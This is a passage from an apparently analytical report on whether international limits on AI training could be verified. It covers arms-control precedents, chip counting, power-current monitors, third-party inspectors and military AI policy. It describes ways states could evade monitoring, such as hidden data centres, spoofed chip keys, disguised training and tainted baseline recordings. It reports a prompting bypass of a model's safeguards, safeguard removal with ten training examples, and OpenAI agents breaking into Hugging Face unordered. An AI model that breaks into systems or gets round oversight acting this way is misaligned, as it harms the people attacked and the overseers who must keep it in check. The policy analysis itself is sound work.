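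The comparison is suggestive, but satellites were not the only thing that had changed. American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites in the early 1960s, so satellite inspection had become better but was not new. According to a footnote in the appendix, the 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missile launchers than the United States. It might have rejected the 1964 freeze even with perfect satellites, just as China might reject an AI freeze that preserved an American lead.

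According to a 1963 American government paper, Moscow's main concern was that inspectors would find targets for a nuclear strike. But the paper also described a "fundamental objection" to any rival source of authority on Soviet territory. That objection is about sovereignty, and it would remain even if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying.

The United States also grew more cautious when inspectors might visit its own sites. In 1984 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed a chemical weapons proposal that would have opened every government facility to mandatory challenge inspections. After the Cold War, Washington turned down the chance of routine inspections of Russian biological facilities, even though the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret weapons programme. A history that Coe and Vaynman quote attributes this primarily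 to a wish to protect the American biodefence programme. The superpowers did find a way to reduce the exposure of secrets in the INF Treaty.

### How far the cases can carry the theory

Coe and Vaynman chose these settings because they differ in period, weapons and type of government. The arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows that the cases are important, but not that they are typical or that the trade-off caused the spending. A few great powers did much of the spending. Their governments had at least begun to discuss limits, so the cases offer little evidence about rivals who never negotiate.

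Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they judge the trade-off severe because they know negotiations failed, or mild because they know negotiations succeeded. Documents written before the outcome, such as the CIA's estimate and the Admiralty's warnings, reduce this risk. The evidence is weaker on the Soviet side, where few internal records from the early Cold War are available and much of what historians know about Soviet motives comes from American analysts.

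To avoid choosing convenient cases, Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 categories of weapons and weapon platforms that states have used since the industrial revolution. They expected agreements to be hardest to reach when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and the technology is widely used. Semiconductors and high-performance computers both fit this description, and no arms control treaty limits them. But the researchers left them out, mainly because they are not weapons or weapon platforms. They added that states had little to gain from restraining such technologies, so counting the missing treaties would have made their theory look stronger than it was. Likewise, the absence of an AI treaty does not by itself show that fear of inspection prevented one.

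In the model, the payoffs determine how much monitoring is enough and both states know that amount, but real governments argue about it. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. A government that wants no deal can always ask for more inspections than its rival could safely allow.

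### A monitor that keeps secrets

Coe and Vaynman suggest having a third party do the monitoring. It would have whatever access it needed but would tell the other side only whether the inspected state was complying. If this worked perfectly, it would remove the trade-off, because the other side would get its assurance without learning anything useful in a war. An international AI agency could be that third party.

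Both states would have to trust the monitor, however. A might fear that it was biased and would keep quiet about cheating, while B might fear that A's spies would penetrate it, as American intelligence reportedly did with UNSCOM. Egel and Vaynman say a third party such as the IAEA could do the job, but only if every party believes it can both detect violations and protect secrets. Getting better at detection may make secrets harder to protect, because an agency that has seen more is a more valuable target for spies.

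UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent by governments, which made it easy for intelligence services to infiltrate. Its successor, set up in 1999, employed its own staff. Employing staff directly reduces the risk of infiltration but doesn't eliminate it, since employees keep their nationalities and foreign intelligence services can recruit them. A frontier AI agency would also need people who understand the most advanced training methods, and most of them work for a few companies in the United States and China.

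Vaynman considered a more technical solution in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). States could use instruments that collect only what they have agreed to reveal, rather than rely on an inspector's discretion. An information barrier, for instance, removes sensitive details from a measurement before anyone sees the result. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm that two objects, such as warheads, are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. But the inspected state also needs proof that the instrument does nothing else, and the other side may have to explain how its equipment works to provide that proof. These instruments also can't protect information that the agreement requires a state to declare, such as the locations of its bases, which an enemy could use to target them.

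Daley applies the same reasoning to data centres and concludes that "trust the inspector" is not adequate security. He wants the inspected party to be able to check what the monitor has collected, kept and passed on.

A third-party monitor would be better suited to enforcing a fixed cap on training runs than to supporting a veto. To enforce a cap, the monitor could in principle report only whether a run had stayed below the limit. A licensing body would need to read the developer's plans and safety argument before training begins. If representatives of member states voted on the application, they would presumably want to see this material too, and some of them would work for the applicant's rivals.

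## Whether limits on AI training could be verified today

A monitor must be able to determine whether a training run stayed below a cap, even if that is all it tells other governments. In a laboratory, researchers can now detect hidden training on a single chip. A government deciding whether to trust its rival would also need to know how many advanced chips the rival has, what they are all being used for, and whether any are running at a site inspectors have not visited.

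In a July 2025 working paper for the American research institute RAND, Baker and colleagues divided the verification of limits on AI training into four checks. The verifier has to confirm that an operator's chips did the work the operator declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that the country has no hidden data centres. The paper drew on 18 interviews with specialists but had not been peer reviewed.

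A government that wants to cheat needs to evade only one of these checks, and will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the government would build a hidden site, and the overall chance of detection would be about 20 per cent.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assumed that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading checks. They therefore suggested that verification and enforcement should raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A three-month run would then take over 25 years, too long to gain the secret lead that would make cheating worthwhile. They thought weaker measures could still be useful, especially in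 combination.

### Six layers

Each of the six layers of monitoring that Baker and colleagues identified could in principle carry out all four checks, so if one layer failed, the others could still do them.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Some features exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them | Code, data and weights, if the chip's protections fail |
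| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware | The same, if the analysis leaks |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use and similar signals with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems | Little from the meters, but much more from the checks on declarations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Whatever staff disclose beyond the agreed subject |
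| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | The same |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepts and hacking | Already in use | Whatever the agencies manage to obtain |

Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they found, but they expected that states could circumvent the first three layers until research made substantial progress. The other three layers need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that vets and watches its staff. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential informants. There will be fewer potential informants if AI takes over more of the research.

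### Counting the chips

An agreement first has to specify which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) studies technical feasibility and sets aside questions of sovereignty. It covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, and it leaves open whether a state could use those to break an agreement.

The simplest way to count AI chips is to inspect data centres in person. States would declare their data centres, and inspectors would check the chips against a register and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart thought this could begin within a year if governments wanted it. New chips would be easier to track than the millions already in use, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

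A register would reveal where a country's computing power is and how much it has. Baker and colleagues considered these facts far less sensitive than information about what the chips do. The register could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk.

Servers in known places could instead estimate a chip's location remotely by sending it signals and timing its replies. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret identifying key and uses it to reply from another machine. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could resist a capable state, and expected more secure ones to take at least two years. Fitting existing chips with a separate processor in a tamper-proof box might take one to two years of development and another year of production.

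Chips can also disappear before anyone registers them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an American case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, which is enough to count as large-scale computing under Baker and colleagues' definition, though frontier developers were approaching hundreds of thousands in early 2025. The smugglers were evading a unilateral export control. An agreement would oblige the receiving government to help stop smuggling, but a government that planned to cheat might buy the smuggled chips itself.

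### What known chips are computing

Methods for checking a declared data centre differ mainly in how much access inspectors need. One of the least intrusive restricts the connections between chips. Chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips running a finished model to answer written questions (inference) need to send little outside their own group. Inspectors could therefore have an operator divide its data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They would check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

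Scher and Thiergart thought this might be one of the most effective methods if governments needed verification soon. But it could obstruct permitted services that handle images or video, and developers might find ways to train with less communication.

Another approach is to measure electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson taught software to recognise permitted work (inference and idling) and flag everything else. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

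Earlier in 2026, two other teams had tested the more obvious approach of teaching software to recognise AI training from labelled examples. According to Kimpson, they reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy in ordinary conditions. When training was disguised in some ways the software had not seen before, detection fell to 43 per cent in one test and as low as 48 per cent in the other. In the second test, an additional check raised detection back to at least 98 per cent.

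These results are encouraging, but monitoring a data centre is much harder than monitoring one chip. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor and the same rate held, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and inspectors could look for patterns across many chips, but nobody has shown that this works at scale. Kimpson also used a tiny model, with 168 million parameters, and did not test an operator who adapted to the monitor.

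The method depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training entirely and raised no alarm to warn the verifier. An inspector could guard against this by reading the code while making the recording, as Scher and Thiergart had proposed. The electrical current reveals no weights or algorithms, but an inspector who reads the code might learn a good deal.

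*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device meant to let a verifier check a data centre's traffic without seeing it. The device sits where the data centre connects to the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but does not reveal the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator can monitor the line to confirm that nothing else is sent. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the verifier. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

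Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of a hidden training run out unnoticed, but it would not directly stop the run. Someone would still have to guard the building against other connections, and the design relies on a separate secure facility that both governments trust.

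The most thorough check would be to rerun part of the training. A developer would keep its code, its data and regular snapshots of the weights, and a trusted computer would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether the results matched. Ideally, the computer would report only whether they matched. But the developer would have to hand over what it most wants to protect, and both governments would have to believe that the computer leaked nothing. A dishonest developer might also fabricate records of computations it never performed.

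*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated this kind of proof as needing research in April 2026. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a related prototype that runs training jobs and signs a record of each one. So far it handles only simpler tasks on tables and images, and it documents only the jobs that engineers submit to it.

### Chips that report on their owners

A chip that logged its own computations could provide the most exact record, since no one would have to infer them from outside. Manufacturers already sell chips with some of the necessary features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used such chips in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic.

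But such features have often failed. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke one of Intel's security modules with a laptop in 2020. They also cite 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported for 2024 in its own technologies and comparable ones from its competitor AMD. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust security features in chips that American companies designed, or the United States would have to trust Chinese ones.

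Chips could also be built to block forbidden work. If they needed regular licences from an international body to run, that body would have a veto built into the hardware. Baker and colleagues warned that such a mechanism could be used against the chips' owner. They described a milder version in which the verifier sees every licence but cannot refuse one.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that no prototype exists of a system that would require several states to approve a training run together. Designers have not settled how to manage the approval keys, which states should hold them, or what happens when one of those states does not respond. Better engineering could make the keys more secure, but governments would have to decide the other two questions.

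### Undeclared sites

Finding secret data centres is probably the weakest step in verification. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and few are likely to contain AI chips. Satellite images can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that this was enough to distinguish an AI data centre from any other. They thought a search might find sites with more than 50,000 chips. But several smaller sites can increasingly train a model together, so Scher and Thiergart preferred to track chips from the factory.

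Inspectors can track chips instead of searching a whole country, if they can account for nearly every chip that factories have made. This works only if the count includes older chips and no one has a secret factory. Scher and Thiergart thought the supply chain was narrow enough to prevent secret production for years, because chipmakers depend on machines that very few companies can build.

A hidden site would also need builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. Intelligence agencies can look for such people without the rival state's consent. But a tip would often need to be followed by an inspection, and the suspected site might be a military base. Inspectors looking for AI chips there could also see unrelated secrets, as weapons inspectors could in Saddam Hussein's palaces.

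### When the same model needs less computation

Even a perfect count of chips becomes less useful as developers learn to train more efficiently. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a system that made a forbidden training run take 100 times as long would lose that advantage in less than seven years. Chips also get faster, which would shorten the time further.

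Baker and colleagues concluded that states probably cannot indefinitely prevent a particular capability from spreading. States could instead use verification to monitor frontier AI development, so that they understood new capabilities and prepared defences before others acquired them. They could gain more time by limiting chip production or large experiments with new algorithms, but at considerable cost.

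They could also lower the cap as methods improved, but they would need to know by how much, and the best evidence would be in the developers' unpublished research. A government that accepted a fixed cap while guarding its algorithms could therefore have to discuss those algorithms to keep the cap effective.

Some dangerous changes to a model need almost no computation. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Enforcing limits on large training runs would not detect such changes. The limits might prevent the most capable models from being built, but they would do little to control copies of existing models.

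### Military and civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies on two measures that give a broader reason for pessimism. Inspectors need to see more when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike (low distinguishability). Each inspection can also expose more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the armed forces and the economy both use the technology widely (high integration).

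| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the two problems combine. The Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. The United States regarded the shuttle as civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, and that disclosing information about American spacecraft could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and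 1989 failed, though the two governments agreed on missile inspections in the same period.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and both armies and companies will use AI for many purposes. They call the challenges "insurmountable" and suggest that states regulate what others do with AI instead of what they possess, although states could then respond only after the damage was done. They base this forecast on the 24 technologies they studied, which did not include AI.

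The forecast also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a cap on training could apply to every large run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then need to recognise large runs but not decide which were military. That would make AI considerably easier to monitor on the first measure, unless states insisted on exempting their armed forces, in which case inspectors would again have to tell military runs from civilian ones.

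A cap helps less with integration, since one data centre may serve banks, ministries and the military. But frontier training takes place at far fewer sites than the use of AI. If developers trained models in separate buildings, inspectors visiting those buildings might learn little about other work, much as a visit to a uranium plant reveals little about a country's tanks. However, developers could no longer switch the chips in those buildings to other work.

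Technologies can also move between the categories. In the 1960s American analysts had trouble telling Soviet missiles from space rockets. Later the Soviet Union put its missiles in silos while its space rockets grew larger, which made the difference easy to see. Vaynman and Volpe think this helped make the missile agreements of the 1970s possible, independently of better satellites. Scher and Thiergart proposed making a similar change on purpose, using chips that run finished models well but train new ones very inefficiently. Not all of today's inference chips are limited enough for that.

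### Unbuilt and impossible

In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) concluded that checks like the IAEA's would fail for AI because it is general-purpose software, whereas nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces. Their objection is strong for finished models, which people can copy and run in many places, but weaker for frontier training, which they acknowledged can require supercomputers. They did recommend a form of approval, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's control over which products reach the market.

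Baker, Cankaya and Gomes are more hopeful about hardware that proves compliance without revealing secrets. Results so far support them on narrow points, such as recognising training from the electrical current a chip draws. None of the 2026 tests and designs described above is a working system for a frontier data centre, let alone a country.

Much of the missing technology looks possible but has not been built. Nothing known rules out a computing facility that both sides trust, more secure chips, or sensors for millions of existing chips. Little money had gone into such work by 2025. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for one leading hardware approach in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced for related work the next year. Even at the higher figure, this funding is less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the smuggling case.

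In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart think governments could often make up for missing technology by granting more access. They think many agreements could be verified even at short notice if the monitored states cooperated and had the political will. But this would mean allowing foreign inspectors, cameras and interviews in the most valuable data centres before the tools that might protect their secrets were ready. A government could reasonably want a limit on AI and still refuse these checks today.

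Other obstacles would remain even if all the equipment worked. No inspection can prove that a country has no hidden site, although states have accepted some uncertainty in every arms control agreement. A fixed limit on computation will not prevent a given capability forever. Sensors can measure a training run without showing whether the resulting model will be dangerous. Scher and Thiergart thought an ideal agreement might require international approval of a developer's safety argument, but they analysed limits on computation instead because the science of AI safety was too undeveloped.

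## AI as a military and strategic asset

Even if scientists learned to tell safe training runs from dangerous ones, governments would still have to weigh the military effects of a veto. Their armed forces use the models that these runs produce, so a body that blocked a run to prevent an accident would also deny them a military capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that states examine any proposed limit for its effect on their own security, and that even well-meant proposals often fail this test.

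### Strategy papers and chip controls

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy on 9 January headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The department wants an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), and it describes the change as a race. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance data. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said about 1.7 million of its 3.5 million staff use AI, up from 80,000 a year earlier, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). Much of this use is presumably for office work.

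A presidential memorandum in June told agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). It also requires companies to get approval before altering models that the military is using (Chen, 2026, *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*). If an international body required changes to such a model as a condition of a licence, the developer might need the Pentagon's permission to make them.

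Chinese policy documents also treat AI as a source of national power. The State Council's 2017 development plan called for AI to support military command and equipment. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology leading a new industrial revolution, and called for systems to warn of its risks. That October the Communist Party's proposals for the next five-year plan called for faster progress towards "intelligentised" armed forces, meaning reliant on AI. China publishes much less than the United States about which models its forces use, but Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned models from DeepSeek, a commercial developer.

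American chip controls rest on the same view of AI. When the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it said China used them to build weapons and to speed up military decisions. The Biden administration added the first export control on model weights in January 2025, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May, according to Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue, which suggests that his administration did not see these chips only as weapons.

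### Who decides what the military may do with a model

Defense One (2026) reported that the January strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". Under that wording, the Pentagon rather than the developer chooses among lawful uses.

Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost a $200 million contract, according to Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and made a deal with OpenAI for classified work. Yet OpenAI says its contracts forbid using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon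 was willing to accept restrictions much like those Anthropic wanted, and the dispute was at least partly about who had final authority over the military's use of AI. A government that would not give that authority to an American supplier is unlikely to give a veto to an international body in which China has a vote.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful AI models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency, a military intelligence agency, decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other partners. The order states that its section on this arrangement does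 not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners to help them defend computer systems. According to a person close to the company in teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

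Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive reportedly told Treasury Secretary Bessent, and the government acted within about a day, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

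Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified his order by the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the government had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. Since 2009 the government had also repeatedly advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export. The rule Lutnick cited names particular countries, but his order applied to foreigners from everywhere. A customer with employees in Canada sued. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not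 require them to.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre rated the safeguards highly.

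The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that, by its own measurements, blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also agreed to work with the government on "releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", according to a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

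Within four weeks of disclaiming any licensing requirement, the administration switched off two models, negotiated the terms of their return and announced its approval. This did not strictly contradict the disclaimer, which covers one section of the order, because Lutnick used export law. But he exercised much the same power over a release as American officials refuse to grant to any international body, and his order took effect immediately. Customers in allied countries also lost access to the models, and their governments had no say.

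The episode is a limited precedent. Lutnick stopped people from using models that Anthropic had already trained, and he did not need to forbid a training run. He was keeping a capability away from foreign rivals, as the United States does with chips, and his reasons had little to do with loss of control.

Michael later said the government could use export controls against uncooperative AI companies. He claimed the government had imposed them on Anthropic two hours after the company refused to withdraw a model, though Infobae noted that nobody had independently confirmed this. He also argued that existing laws were enough, and warned that 535 members of Congress might write a rule that could "kill the industry". Rasser, by contrast, wants Congress to create a review agency with defined emergency powers, and wants allied countries to recognise one another's reviews. His plan would give allies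 some influence over what counts as safe while leaving each government free to decide for itself.

### One training run, many uses

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so a body that approved the training run behind the public product would also have approved the more dangerous version. The armed forces also don't need a training run of their own. The Pentagon planned to put xAI's Grok, a commercial chatbot, on both classified and unclassified networks, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

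An AI system built for a civilian purpose may also have military uses. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small drug company that had no interest in weapons but whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many others that the software predicted to be far more toxic.

A licensing body would have to consider military consequences even if its founders told it to consider only safety. If it refused a training run because the model might escape its developer's control, the applicant's government would go without a better tool for finding flaws in enemy networks, and its generals would ask whether a rival state had lost as much. If the body approved the run, the rival's generals would object that it had helped to arm an opponent.

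Secrecy makes such an assessment even harder. Inspectors can count a country's shells without making them less effective, but Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that cyber weapons get almost all their value from secrecy, because a target that learns of a flaw can repair it. A detailed report by the body on what a model could attack would therefore help the potential victims.

### How existing law leaves defence out

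Legislators have so far avoided this problem by exempting military AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. A system sold to both banks and armies must still meet the Act's requirements, but the armies' use of it remains exempt. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, which gives a body outside any member state's government the power to stop a release.

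The member states could accept this partly because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each of them. Even these countries, which share a parliament and a court, did not give the EU control over military AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States signed it under President Biden. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. National rules sometimes contain similar exceptions. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite bans on biological and chemical weapons research that allow governments to do such research to develop countermeasures.

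These exemptions work because the laws mostly regulate how people sell and use AI, and a court can consider what a system is for. But a general-purpose model has no single use when its training begins, so if a treaty on training runs contained the same exemption, a government could call any run military. That claim would often be plausible in the United States, where over a million Pentagon staff use AI. A treaty without the exemption would cover military AI, which the drafters of both existing laws chose to leave out.

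### Have great powers ever given up a weapon they could not replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers agreed to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller states have given up such weapons, they argue, because a great power could protect them, but great powers have no such protector.

The table tries the claim on four agreements or groups of agreements.

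| Technology | What the major powers agreed to give up | What they could use instead | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Development, production and stockpiles | Nuclear weapons | Yes, with a doubt about the Soviet Union |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Development, production, stockpiles and use | Nuclear and precise conventional weapons | Yes |
| Missile defence (1972) | All but a few interceptors, and development of mobile and space-based systems | The threat of retaliation | Mostly |
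| Nuclear tests (1963 and 1996) | Tests above ground, then all test explosions | Underground tests, then simulation | Only if simulation counts as a substitute |

The best evidence from the time concerns biological weapons. British analysts wrote that such weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". They could also harm the side that used them, and a ban kept a cheap weapon of mass destruction away from poorer states. However, the Soviet Union continued its secret programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that states could accept the convention without verification because violations did not critically threaten their security. That may explain why the others signed, but the Soviet leadership evidently did not regard nuclear weapons as a full substitute.

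Chemical weapons also fit the claim, since armies had learned to protect their troops and had better ways to destroy targets. The United States and Russia declared about 28,000 and 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, respectively, and destroyed them under international inspection. The claim would be false without its exception for weapons that have substitutes, because the major powers gave up this whole class of weapons.

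Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the ABM Treaty as a limit on deploying missile defence technology that would not have changed the strategic balance, and say the United States left once the technology began to look viable. The treaty was somewhat stricter than this suggests, because it also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It would also have been unnecessary if neither government had thought that defences might one day work. Still, even without missile defences, each side could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

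Nuclear testing is the hardest case for the claim, since nothing replaces nuclear weapons and testing was the main way to develop new ones. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and all five recognised nuclear powers signed the comprehensive test ban of 1996. But the treaty has never entered into force, and the United States and China have not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The restraint has mostly been voluntary, and each government kept the weapons it had already tested. By 1996 the United States had conducted more than a thousand tests and could simulate others on computers, while China had conducted about 45.

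A cap on training runs would resemble a test ban more than a ban on biological weapons, because governments would keep their existing models and give up one means of building better ones. The test ban shows that great powers will sometimes accept such a limit when they think their present weapons are good enough, and that they can easily reserve the right to withdraw.

The generalisation rests on few cases. Nuclear weapons may be the only modern military technology that is so powerful and so hard to replace. The great powers have seriously discussed abolishing them only a few times, notably in the UN talks of the 1940s and when President Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavík in 1986. The lack of a precedent among so few cases suggests that an AI veto would be difficult to achieve, but it does not show that one is impossible.

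Whether states would accept a veto depends largely on whether they expect the next AI model to add as much strategic advantage as the last. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, one more warhead added little, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say this made the START reductions possible. They say it is unknown whether AI will reach a similar plateau. American and Chinese planners currently seem to expect that it will not.

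### A weapon that might harm its owner

The comparison with weapons is weak in one respect, because an AI system that escaped control could injure the country that built it, whereas a missile in its silo is dangerous mainly to the enemy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, nobody had ordered them to. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that many of AI's most severe dangers arise during development, as some did in the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not, and the US government went ahead without seeking any other country's consent.

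A state that gives up an AI system it could not control loses no usable weapon. Biological weapons were easier to ban partly because they threatened the side that used them. If officials came to see the most advanced AI the same way, they might accept a ban on it even without a substitute.

A survey of Pentagon projects gives little sign that armed forces become cautious about the AI they use now simply because it might fail them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Only six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ. The office that manages education on the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are a small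 sample, and some were at an early stage.

If an AI system could endanger the state that owns it, that state's government has a reason to stop its own unsafe training runs, which it can do without a treaty. An international veto would also give it a say over a rival's runs, which is more valuable if a foreign accident could cause as much harm as a foreign attack. The United States can already slow Chinese developers through its chip licences, without giving China any say in return. China has no comparable leverage over American developers, so a veto could be a substantial gain for it.

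## Commercial stakes and national champions

American export licensing rules for chips slow Chinese developers, but they also cost American companies sales. A veto over training would put far larger sums at risk. Governments now treat several AI developers as national champions, firms whose success they regard as a national interest. Such a firm's interests can become government policy through lobbying, or because ministers want the growth, exports and tax revenue that its success would bring.

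### What a refusal would cost

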